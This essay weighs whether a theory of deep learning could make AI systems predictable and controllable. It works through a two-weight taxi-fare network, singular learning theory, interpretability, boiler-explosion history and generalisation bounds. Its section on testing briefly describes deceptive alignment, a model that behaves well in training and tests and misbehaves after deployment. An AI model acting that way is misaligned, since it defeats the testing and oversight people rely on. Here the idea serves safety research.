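# Can a theory of deep networks make AI systems more predictable and controllable?

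## What a theory of deep networks is, and what it would have to predict and control

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers that each work on the output of the one before. In a process called training, a computer adjusts these numbers in small steps until the function gives good answers on a large collection of examples. Language models, image generators and most other systems now called AI are deep neural networks, and the large ones have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers.

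Engineers found the methods for training deep networks largely by trial and error. They can measure how well a trained network performs, but they cannot calculate its behavior in advance the way a bridge engineer calculates a load. Some researchers think a theory of deep networks would make AI systems more predictable and easier to control. Such a theory would be a mathematical account, checked by experiment, of how networks learn and what they compute after training. Others reply that theory lags behind practice, works at the wrong level of detail, or would arrive too late to matter. The dispute is hard to judge in general because "predict" and "control" each cover several things, and a theory can provide one of them without the rest.

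### Training, on a network with two weights

In a toy example, a network estimates a taxi fare from two inputs, the kilometres travelled and the minutes taken. It multiplies the kilometres by a number u and the minutes by a number v, then adds the results. Its parameters, or weights, are u and v. The training data are records of past rides, each of which covered one kilometre, took one minute and cost two euros. For these rides the network's estimate is u + v, so it is right whenever u + v = 2.

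Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does. Here it can be the squared error, (u + v − 2)². Gradient descent, the standard method, computes the slope of the loss, which is how steeply it rises or falls as each parameter changes, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, scales the size of the move. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before training starts. In the taxi network the slope is 2(u + v − 2) for both weights, so every step adds the same amount to each. Starting from u = v = 0 with η = 0.1, the first step takes both weights to 0.4 and the loss from 4 to 1.44. Each step reduces the error to 60% of its previous size. After ten steps the network's output is about a cent off, and the weights eventually settle at u = v = 1.

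Generalisation is how a trained network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. The network correctly gives a fare of six euros for a ride of three kilometres and three minutes. In a traffic jam where one kilometre takes ten minutes, it gives 11 euros. If training had started from u = 1, v = −1 instead, the loss would have been exactly the same at every step, but the weights would have ended at u = 2, v = 0, and the ride in the jam would cost 2 euros. Starting from u = −1, v = 1 leads to a fare of 20 euros. The three training runs have identical loss curves and give identical answers on every ride that resembles the records, but they give different fares in the jam. Researchers use the term underspecification when many different networks fit the same data equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

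Real networks have many layers between input and output, and they apply a simple nonlinear function to the numbers along the way, which lets them compute more than weighted sums. The procedure is otherwise the same. In pre-training, developers train a language model on trillions of tokens (fragments of text), with a loss that measures how badly it predicts the next token. In fine-tuning, they continue training, usually for much less time, on examples chosen to bring out some behaviour, such as following instructions.

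Fine-tuning the taxi network on one kind of ride can also make its predictions worse for another. Suppose the city charges by distance alone, and a developer fine-tunes the network from u = v = 1 on a single jam ride that cost 2 euros. The minutes input is ten times as large as the kilometres input, so gradient descent changes v ten times as much as u. With a small enough learning rate, the weights stop near u = 0.91, v = 0.11. The network now predicts the right fare for the jam ride, but it predicts 1.02 euros for an ordinary ride that costs 2. If the developer had trained on both kinds of ride, only the true tariff, u = 2 and v = 0, would have fitted.

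### Complexity, with nothing hidden

Anyone can work all of this out on paper for a network with two weights. Large networks are much harder to analyze, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". A deep learning system has four ingredients: an architecture (the layout of the function), a dataset, a task that the loss expresses, and a learning rule with its starting point and hyperparameters. Developers can write down all four, and they can record every weight, gradient and activation (an intermediate number inside the network) at every step. They also know the equations of motion from the start, which scientists who study most other complex systems have to infer from observation. But the ingredients interact nonlinearly across an enormous number of coupled quantities, and no one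 has yet found a simple description of real data.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, reaches much the same diagnosis and distinguishes two ways to predict: by deduction, as with the taxi network, or by extending a regularity found in past experiments. Deep learning relies mostly on the second. Nguyen writes that its regularities are often robust but tend to hold only in settings close to the ones where researchers found them, whereas the same gravity acts on the earth's surface and holds the moon in orbit.

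### Three kinds of theory

Simon and colleagues call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics". It treats training as the motion of the parameters through the space of possible settings, with the gradient acting as a force. It aims to describe large-scale averages such as the loss without tracking every parameter, much as the physics of gases does without tracking every particle. The taxi network gives a small example of such a result. Both weights always receive the same push, so u − v never changes, and anyone who knows its starting value can calculate where training will end. Simon and colleagues point to conserved quantities in real networks too, which follow from symmetries in how the network's output depends on its parameters. Ordinary training, which uses random batches of data, breaks these conservation laws only weakly and in predictable ways.

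Their case that such a theory is emerging rests on five lines of evidence: simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly; limits, such as infinitely wide layers, in which behaviour becomes simple; empirical laws that connect large-scale measurements; theories that separate the effects of different hyperparameters; and patterns that recur across very different networks. They want the finished theory to start from first principles, make quantitative claims that experiments can refute, and be "humble", meaning explicit about where it breaks down. Their practical goals include less hyperparameter tuning, tools for designing datasets, and a firmer basis for safety work. They list ten open problems they expect the theory to solve within the next decade, including how to formally define the features that networks learn. In *Quick Paper Review*, a sympathetic but unconvinced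 reader thinks they have made a better case that some theory exists than that it is useful or broad.

Singular learning theory (SLT), which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, starts from the fact that many parameter settings can give the same function. On the taxi records, every pair with u + v = 2 fits equally well, so the loss is lowest along a line instead of at a single point. Large networks have a lot of this freedom. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, the host mentions that scaling one neuron (a single unit in a layer) down and another up can leave the output unchanged. Other freedoms exist only at special settings. If two weights are multiplied together and the right product is zero, either can vary while the other stays at zero, but not both at once. The best settings therefore form two lines, which cross where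 both weights are zero. At that crossing, the usual statistical picture of one best setting at the bottom of a bowl fails, and SLT supplies the mathematics needed there.

Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, which measures a solution's complexity and is low when many nearby parameter settings do equally well. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lower coefficient. But the coefficient is the same all along the taxi network's valley, so it gives no reason to expect a fare of 2 euros rather than 20. Also, most results in SLT concern Bayesian inference, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they account for the data, whereas gradient descent follows one path and may not end at the most probable setting. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) acknowledges this gap but defends the theory as a guide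 that has proved useful in experiments on how networks develop.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a trained network for the algorithm it runs. They search for features, which are internal quantities that represent something recognisable, and for circuits, which are the connected parts that compute with those features. They then test their guesses by intervening on the network. In the taxi network with u = v = 1, for example, one could guess that v carries the charge for time, set v to zero, and see the jam fare drop from 11 euros to 1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such work is needed, saying "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The paper traces the field from studies of image networks, which found that early layers detect edges, to work on circuits in language models. It describes the field's aim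 as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour, but leaves open whether present methods suffice for the failures that ordinary testing misses.

Simon and colleagues suggest that learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals its psychology. They see SLT as pursuing the same goal as their own programme with different tools. The analogy is helpful as long as one remembers how far physics is from psychology. *Quick Paper Review* presses this point, arguing that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, and therefore no hope of auditing it.

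Whether the levels connect is partly an experimental question. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tried to connect two of them in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. At 154 checkpoints saved during training, they measured how steeply the loss rises when they disturb each of the model's 144 components, and how much the model's bracket-matching predictions depend on that component. Changes in the two measurements were moderately correlated (median rank correlation 0.51), but largely because both followed a model-wide trend.

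### The yardstick

Predicting here means stating a property of a network before anyone measures it, with an error that others can check. One might want to predict four properties.

The course of training is the easiest to picture. In the taxi network, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 4η, so we know before training that a learning rate above 0.5 will make the error grow. Average performance is the expected loss on new data of the same kind as the training data. A particular ability is narrower and can be hard to define. Ji and colleagues asked Pythia-1B to close nested brackets of four types, and it predicted the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. But 77% of its misses were opening brackets, which the rules also allowed at those points. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first at 86% of positions. Anyone who forecasts "the ability to match brackets"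 has to say which of these numbers they mean. The last thing to predict is behaviour in a new situation, such as the taxi in the jam. The three training runs above had the same course of training and the same average performance, so a forecaster could have predicted both exactly without knowing what any of the networks would do in the jam.

Controlling a network means making a chosen change to its training, or to the network itself, that produces a chosen change in behaviour without large side effects. Fine-tuning on one jam ride fails this test because it nearly halved the ordinary fare. An engineer may want to control three things. The first is the training run, which should stay stable and end within budget; choosing η below 0.5 does that. The second is what the network learns, which the developer of the taxi network can settle by adding jam rides to the records. The third is the behaviour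 of the finished model, which the engineer can change, for instance, by editing v directly or limiting the output. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) divides the system more finely, into ten layers from hardware to society, and stresses that a change at one layer affects the layers above it. An engineer who controls the training run well may therefore change what the network learns without meaning to.

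A theory can make average-case predictions or give worst-case guarantees, which cover every input in some stated set. Simon and colleagues say they prefer accurate averages to rigorous bounds. Suppose that one taxi ride in ten thousand meets a jam and the network overcharges it by 9 euros. The average error is then less than a tenth of a cent, and a theory that predicted it would be an excellent average-case theory. An engineer planning a training run needs this kind of prediction. It is much less reassuring when people search for inputs that make a system misbehave, because they do not choose their inputs at random. Perrier argues that an intermediate option, a bound that holds with high probability, is a more practical goal for systems whose outputs are partly random.

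Prediction and control are also possible without each other. One of the dependable regularities of deep learning that Nguyen lists is catastrophic forgetting, in which models retrained on new data lose much of what they had learned before. An engineer who knows this can predict the damage before fine-tuning begins, but that knowledge alone doesn't provide a way to prevent it. Conversely, a taxi firm can limit fares without examining or understanding the network. If it caps every fare at 3 euros per kilometre, no passenger in a jam will pay 11 euros for one kilometre again, whatever the weights u and v are. But the cap doesn't stop the fine-tuned network from charging 1.02 euros for a two-euro ride, because whoever wrote it was thinking of fares that were too high.

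## The argument for theory, and the steam engine as its precedent

The case for a theory of deep networks is about errors that nobody thinks of in advance, such as the fares that were too low for the cap to catch. *You Are What You Eat*, whose authors include Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, makes this case in terms of alignment, which it defines as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. The paper compares AI developers to chemical engineers. Both control the ingredients and conditions of a process, and developers can even forecast the loss of the model that comes out. But a chemical engineer also knows in advance what properties the product will have. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

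1. Developers align models mainly by shaping the data they train on.
2. The data affect a model's behaviour only through the internal structure that training builds.
3. Networks with equal loss can differ in structure, and so behave differently in new situations.
4. Tests sample only situations that testers know about.
5. So assurance about new situations needs a theory that links data, structure and generalisation.

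### How well the premises hold up

The claim about data describes current practice well. In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune a model on tasks paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's preferences between answers and train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Hoogland points out in his 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that developers use much the same reinforcement learning to teach mathematics, with an automatic check of the answer in place of human preferences. The paper acknowledges that a model trained by reinforcement learning produces some of its own training data through its actions, so developers don't choose all of it.

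Training data affect a network's behavior through its internal structure almost by definition, because once training ends, the output depends only on the weights and the input. It is still unclear whether that structure is orderly enough for people to understand. *You Are What You Eat* predicts that most learned programs will be messy ensembles of partial programs and rules of thumb. Data also don't determine the structure alone, since the taxi networks' final weights depended on where training started as well. When an audience member asked Hoogland why data should matter most, he answered that one architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations.

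His answer slightly weakens the case for worrying about underspecification. The taxi example shows that networks with equal loss can disagree, but how often large networks do so, and about what, is an empirical question. If networks trained on the same data usually learn similar representations, they may also agree on most new inputs, and serious disagreements would be rare.

They could still be very hard to find. The classic worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves exactly like an aligned one throughout training and starts to misbehave after deployment. Its training loss would be the same as an aligned model's. More data would narrow the set of networks that fit, as jam rides did for the taxi, but developers can only add data from situations they have thought of. Singular learning theory also suggests that training can settle on a simpler solution even when the intended one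 fits the data best.

### What a million clean tests prove

Suppose a system fails with the same small probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run a million independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which is about 5% if p is 3 in a million and lower if p is higher. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million.

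That bound still allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower it to three, the testers would need to run a billion trials without a failure, as many trials as there are uses. Three thousand failures in a billion would be an excellent record if they were clumsy answers, but not if they were successful attempts to get help with a weapon.

The bound also holds only if use resembles the tests. Suppose again that one taxi ride in ten thousand hits a traffic jam, but that none of the testers' million rides did. The network with u = v = 1 passes every test and then overcharges 100,000 passengers in a billion rides. If the testers had sampled their rides at random from real ones, about a hundred would have hit a jam, and the testers would have noticed the overcharging. But they can't sample uses that haven't happened yet, and a deceptively aligned model would behave differently in tests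 than in use no matter how many tests they ran.

Testers can also invent strange situations and search hard for inputs that cause failures, rather than sampling passively. This finds failures that random trials would miss, but when a search finds nothing, no simple formula converts that result into a failure rate.

So behavioural tests alone cannot provide high assurance in unfamiliar conditions. The argument is weakest where it concludes from this that a theory is needed. The central claim of *You Are What You Eat* is only that understanding is necessary if one wants to solve alignment by shaping the data. Developers can also limit what a model can do, monitor it in use, or examine each finished model without a general theory of how it came to be that way. And a theory that predicted only the loss, however accurately, would not be enough.

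### What made boilers safer

The paper uses the history of the steam engine to answer the objection that empirical methods are enough. Engineers brought machine learning to its present level with almost no theory of how structure relates to generalisation, so the objection is that perhaps they can keep aligning models by trial and error too. The Industrial Revolution also began with tinkering, but as engineers pushed steam engines to higher pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents and governments investigated. According to the paper, a deeper understanding of thermodynamics became necessary for safety.

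Hoogland describes an 1817 boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich that killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests and wrought iron instead of cast iron, and asked for research into the behaviour of steam. He says an understanding of steam came two to five decades later, with thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases.

Simon and colleagues use the same example for a different purpose. They say that steam engines helped to motivate thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engines. Their claim is about how technology contributes to science, and it can be true even if thermodynamics never prevented an explosion. The comparison with computing also predates deep learning. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) applied it to programs that control dangerous machinery.

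Historians have counted the explosions. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, gives these figures from a parliamentary inquiry:

| Decade | Recorded explosions | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 | 36 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 | 21 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 | 118 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 | 338 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 | 588 |
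| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 | 926 |

The early numbers are almost certainly too low, and some of the rise reflects better records and more boilers. But between about 1840 and 1869, deaths rose faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. Rudolf Clausius and Lord Kelvin set out the second law of thermodynamics around 1850, and the two worst decades in the table came afterwards.

Deaths from boiler explosions began to fall around 1870, while the use of boilers was still growing quickly. Explosions killed about 41 people a year from 1878 to 1885, compared with 71 a year in the 1860s. Bartrip finds the decline hard to explain and lists several possible causes, which do not include thermodynamics. Manufacturers braced the flat ends of boilers, drilled and riveted plates by machine, and from 1865 replaced wrought iron with stronger mild steel, which he thinks was perhaps the most important change.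 Private inspection, better-trained workers, better medical care and an 1880 law on employers' liability may also have helped.

He also doubts how much inspection achieved in Britain. Boilers under private inspection had good safety records, but in 1870 inspectors covered fewer than one boiler in five, and the owners who paid for inspection may already have been more careful. Elsewhere, users put bricks on safety valves to get more pressure, and a factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

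American steamboats provide better evidence, because Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, could compare explosions with the distance people travelled. Their annual figures average about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29 and 8 in 1848–52. Regulation contributed little to this improvement. A federal law of 1838 required inspections but set no criteria for them, and it had no measurable effect. The economists attribute the trend to gradual changes in equipment and management, such as a pump that kept feeding water to the boilers while a boat was docked. Boatmen had long known that explosions were associated with low water in the boilers, but they didn't know why.

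In 1852 Congress passed a stricter law. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which the law capped at 110 pounds per square inch. Owners had to fit a safety valve in a locked case and use iron plate stamped by quality. From 1853 to 1857 the average fell to 2.4 explosions per billion person-miles. By extending the earlier trend, Langlois and colleagues estimate that without the law the rate would have been 9.5 in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual rate was 2.2 in both years. They think the law, especially its pressure tests, was the likely cause of the sudden drop, but they cannot rule out others.

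Science played a part as well. After an explosion in 1830 killed about 60 people, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They refuted a popular belief that boilers exploded because the water inside split into hydrogen and oxygen, and they showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. Few people on the rivers read the report until the Patent Office circulated long extracts in 1849. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but they haven't tested that idea, because their statistical models include no measure of research.

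The same scientific effort led to the Evans safety guard, which used an alloy with a low melting point to warn of an overheated boiler. According to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), the Treasury Department had installed it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. The guard apparently did not work well. Steamboat engineers called it "humbug", and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

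On land, American boilers stayed dangerous for much longer. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, reports that 170 explosions killed 259 people in the previous year. In the history *Learning from Ignorance* (2013), the engineering consultant Thomson writes that explosions happened almost daily by the end of the century. On 20 March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier, and the official explanation was a "hidden defect". Massachusetts adopted strict boiler rules in 1908, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national code in 1914, which most states later wrote into law. By about 1970 explosions had almost disappeared, although pressures had risen from about 10 atmospheres in the nineteenth century to as much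 as 160. Thomson credits better operation, steel, welding and methods of finding flaws inside metal, along with a better understanding of how metal fractures.

The early history of boiler safety favours the empirical side. Most of the improvement that historians can identify came from better materials and workmanship, pressure tests and enforceable rules. Thermodynamics explains how much work an engine can get out of heat, but it isn't enough to calculate when a riveted plate will tear. Theory did contribute later, when engineers wanted much higher pressures with almost no failures, but they needed a theory of fracture. The lesson for AI, if there is one, is to study how networks fail and to develop tools like the radiography that revealed cracks no inspector could see from outside. That is closer to mechanistic interpretability than to a general physics of training.

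The empirical route also killed many people. The deaths recorded in the table add up to 1,565 in Britain alone. Engineers could learn from the explosions because each one was local and left other boilers to improve. *You Are What You Eat* raises the concern that advanced AI systems may push the world into conditions far from anything in their training data. If a failure in those conditions could do far more damage than a boiler explosion, waiting to learn from it would be a poor plan. The paper's other example, nuclear power, fits this concern better because physicists understood chain reactions before anyone built a reactor. But it is a weaker parallel to deep learning, which began with tinkering.

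### Regulating what one cannot describe

Simon and colleagues also want a theory because they expect some regulation of AI to be necessary, and they argue that it is difficult to regulate a technology we cannot clearly describe. A theory that identified the relevant variables and mechanisms of large models could make oversight easier.

The history of boilers supports part of this argument. The law of 1852 and the code of 1914 both relied on quantities that an inspector could measure, such as working pressure and the distance between rows of rivets. Lawmakers could write these rules without a finished theory, but they needed a variable with a known connection to the danger. AI regulators have no such variable for behaviour in new situations. The loss is easy to measure, but underspecification makes it a poor guide to such behaviour. A theory that identified a better quantity to measure would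 be useful even if it were far from complete.

Describing a danger does not guarantee that anyone will regulate it. Bartrip recounts that witnesses before a parliamentary committee in 1870 and 1871 agreed that bad construction and misuse caused most boiler explosions. The committee still rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. The law Parliament passed in 1882 provided only for inquiries after explosions.

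### Whether the understanding is attainable

*You Are What You Eat* also addresses the opposite objection, that a deep understanding of how data shape structure and generalisation would be valuable but is out of reach, so researchers should focus instead on policy and on guardrails around deployed systems. The paper replies that an extreme version of this pessimism is already hard to defend, because researchers have found rich, interpretable structure in large language models with sparse autoencoders. These re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large set. It adds that larger models might even be easier to interpret, if their extra capacity lets them settle on simpler structures that many models share.

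This reply shows that some understanding is possible, but the argument for theory requires more. Someone who can identify a feature in a model may still be unable to predict how the model will act in an untested situation. The paper concedes that it is "quite plausible" that the degree of understanding needed for safety is intractable. It cites the history of science as grounds for hope, quoting the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the deep interior of a star seems less accessible to investigation than any other region of the universe. Astronomers did come to understand stars, but Eddington's difficulty was that no telescope could see inside one, whereas the difficulty with networks is their complexity.

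## Networks that fit random labels, and why older learning theory failed

Mathematicians had a general theory of learning, called statistical learning theory, before deep networks became useful. Its failure to account for these networks is the best historical evidence that theory lags behind practice. The theory deals with how well a rule that fits its training examples will do on new examples of the same kind. The earlier calculation about a million clean tests doesn't answer this, because those tests had no influence on which system was chosen. Training picks a rule because it does well on the training examples, and with enough rules to choose from, some bad ones will fit those examples by luck.

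Classical theory therefore adds a penalty for the richness of the choice. Suppose a learner picks one of N rules after seeing n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N rules satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With a million rules, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.3 percentage points. So, with 95% confidence, a rule that fits all the examples gets at most 1.3% of new ones wrong. We can calculate this limit without collecting test data or knowing how the learner chose the rule.

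The same formula is useless for a deep network. A network with 1.65 million 32-bit weights has about 2^53,000,000 possible settings, so the penalty comes to about 1,900 percentage points. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because it allows an error of 100% or more. Awareness of this gap between theory and practice goes back to at least 1996, according to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022). But counting settings is a crude measure, because many of them give nearly the same function. The user LawrenceC recalls cautious optimism in early 2016 that theorists would find a better measure, by which the networks people train are simple (*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026).

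### Fifty thousand photographs with meaningless labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ended much of that optimism with a simple experiment. They trained standard image classifiers on the true labels, and then again after replacing every training label with a random one. A photograph of a cat might now count as a truck, and nothing in a picture helped to predict its label. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. These are the accuracies, in percent, without explicit regularisation (extra measures, such as a penalty on large weights, that are meant to discourage memorising):

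| Network and dataset | True labels, training images | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
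| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Guessing would correctly label 10% of new CIFAR-10 images and 0.1% of new ImageNet images. The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly and learned nothing else from them. Training took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with true labels, by LawrenceC's reading, but the researchers didn't need to change any hyperparameters. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. So a network can memorise wrong labels and still learn from the right ones.

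Regularisation doesn't explain why the same networks do well on true labels. On ImageNet, a network with two common regularisers still fitted 91% of the random labels. With true labels, removing all regularisation lowered accuracy on new images from 78% to 60%, which is still about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing. The one exception was AlexNet, which could no longer fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with a penalty on large weights.

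Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. Their construction projects the examples onto a line, where each has its own position, and gives each example a unit that starts to respond just before that position. One can then set the output weights from left to right, choosing each to fit its unit's example without changing the network's output on earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, memorising the labels this way takes about 102,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

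### Why the bound becomes empty

One standard measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, closely resembles the experiment. Take a yes-or-no problem and code the answers as +1 and −1. Toss a fair coin for each of the n examples to get random labels σ₁, …, σₙ, find the rule h in the class H that agrees with them best, and average that agreement over all possible tosses:

R(H) = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

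The agreement is 1 if a rule matches every label and 0 if it matches half of them. If H contains only the rules "always yes" and "always no", the better one matches whichever label came up more often. That gives R(H) ≈ 0.08 for 100 examples and 0.008 for 10,000. If H can fit any labels, the best agreement is 1 for every set of tosses, so R(H) = 1 however many examples there are.

With high probability, the test error is at most the training error plus R(H), plus a small term that shrinks as n grows. This bound is informative for the class of two rules, but for a class that can fit any labels, it guarantees only that the test error is at most 100%. Zhang and colleagues expect R(H) to be about 1 for their networks, since ordinary training fit random labels almost perfectly.

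A better measure of the model class would not have helped. With true labels, the small Inception network's test error was 14 percentage points above its training error. With random labels the gap was 90 points, although the architecture and the training method were the same. A bound that depends only on those two things has to hold in both cases, so it can't be lower than 90 points. The same argument applies to uniform stability, which measures how much a training method's result depends on any single example. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the paper, had based a bound on uniform stability the year before. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still concludes that deep networks do not have a simple model class, "even in the effective sense".

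### Tighter bounds that grow with the data

The remaining option was a bound that also depended on the trained network itself, which might have smaller weights after training on true labels than on random ones. LawrenceC's follow-up post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes several attempts at such a bound from 2017 and 2018. Roughly, each bound is a measure of the size of the trained weights, divided by √n and by the margin, which is how decisively the network gets its training examples right.

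Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change with the amount of data by training five-layer networks on samples of different sizes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data reduced it by a factor of 2.7. The same increase in data raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8, since they grew at least as fast as n^0.68. The bounds rose because the measures of weight size grew with the data, so they don't explain why the networks improved. The problem was less severe when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

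They then proved that in some cases no bound of this type can work, however tight. These bounds all rely on uniform convergence, which means that for almost every training set, the training error and test error are close for every rule in the class at once. Their simplest counterexample is a linear classifier, like the taxi network but with many more inputs. A few inputs carry a signal that reveals the right class. The rest, which far outnumber the training examples, carry random noise. After one step of gradient descent, the weights contain the signal plus the sum of the noise from all the training examples.

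Suppose the classifier's score is positive when its answer is right. On a training example, the signal contributes 4 and the memorised noise about 32, for a score of about 36. On a new example, the noise matches almost nothing in the weights, so the score is about 4 and the classifier is still right. But reversing the noise in a training example changes the score to about 4 − 32 = −28, which makes the classifier wrong.

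Since the noise is symmetric, the reversed training set is just as likely as the original. A uniform bound must hold for nearly all likely datasets, and for most classifiers these include a dataset that the classifier gets entirely wrong. The bound is therefore near 100%, although the true test error is close to zero. Narrowing the class of classifiers further doesn't help, because Nagarajan and Kolter had already discarded every classifier that training would not produce.

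They found the same effect in a two-layer network trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its error on new points fell as the training set grew. But when the researchers moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them, even with about 60,000 points. They conjecture that deep networks in general are simple on a large scale, with many small irregularities around the training data. Their proof does not settle whether uniform convergence can work for networks with explicit regularisation.

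### Decades without a theory

Simon and colleagues state the objection that follows from this history: competent researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades and would have found one if it existed. LawrenceC argues in a follow-up post that almost a decade after the random-label experiment, nobody has a result of the kind that would explain generalisation. Another LessWrong post, *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, criticises classical theory for its assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives, and suggests building on singular learning theory instead.

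LawrenceC also wrote *Quick Paper Review*, the sceptical response to Simon and colleagues, but he partly changed his mind within days. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he explains that he already knew of one clear practical success, a method for carrying hyperparameters over from small networks to large ones, but had credited it to the genius of one mathematician, Greg Yang. When he reread the literature, he found that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals travel through very wide random networks. The method therefore came from a research tradition in which results accumulated and experiments confirmed predictions.

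This is good evidence against the claim that theory never achieves anything, but it does not address the original puzzle. LawrenceC still considers the 2016 and 2019 results "genuinely damning" for the older bounds, and he thinks the newer work addresses different questions. When a reader objected that the hyperparameter method seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, he largely agreed. He wrote under his first post that he favours much more theory research, and that his complaint about learning mechanics is its lowered ambition.

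Simon and colleagues reply that successful deep networks are recent, that the field now attracts many more people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. The last point is true, but someone could defend a failing research programme the same way. The first is stronger, because successful networks have made the search for a theory an experimental science. The random-label experiment shows the value of this, since it took few resources to run and ruled out a whole family of explanations at once.

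### The older theory that survives

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disputes that learning theory failed at all. In his view, people were looking at the wrong part of it. An alternative known since the 1990s replaces the number of rules with a weighting. Before seeing the data, one gives every possible rule h a share P(h) of a total of 1, and the penalty becomes

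√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If all N rules get equal shares, the result is the classical formula. If rules that fit in a short computer file get larger shares, the penalty depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, not on how many other networks training might have produced. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains that a learner whose built-in preferences suit the data should get a better guarantee. PAC-Bayes bounds refine this idea by covering a spread of similar networks together.

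With 50,000 examples, a network that compresses to 1,400 bits has a penalty of about 10 points. A network that has memorised random labels cannot be compressed nearly that far. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to write down, and almost no such list has a much shorter description. A compressed network that reproduces the labels must therefore be about that long, which puts the penalty above 100 points. So the bound can be informative for true labels and is correctly vacuous for random ones.

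Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who showed with at least 95% probability that a network with millions of parameters had a CIFAR-10 test error of at most 16.6%. He adds that researchers have since obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of parameters, and that recent bounds get tighter as models grow. For language models, the bounds apply to the average loss in predicting text and don't guarantee that an answer is true or safe.

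He also argues that other models besides deep networks can fit noise. His example is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty on each coefficient that increases with the power. It fits a simple curve to orderly data but passes through every point when the data is pure noise. He concludes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did".

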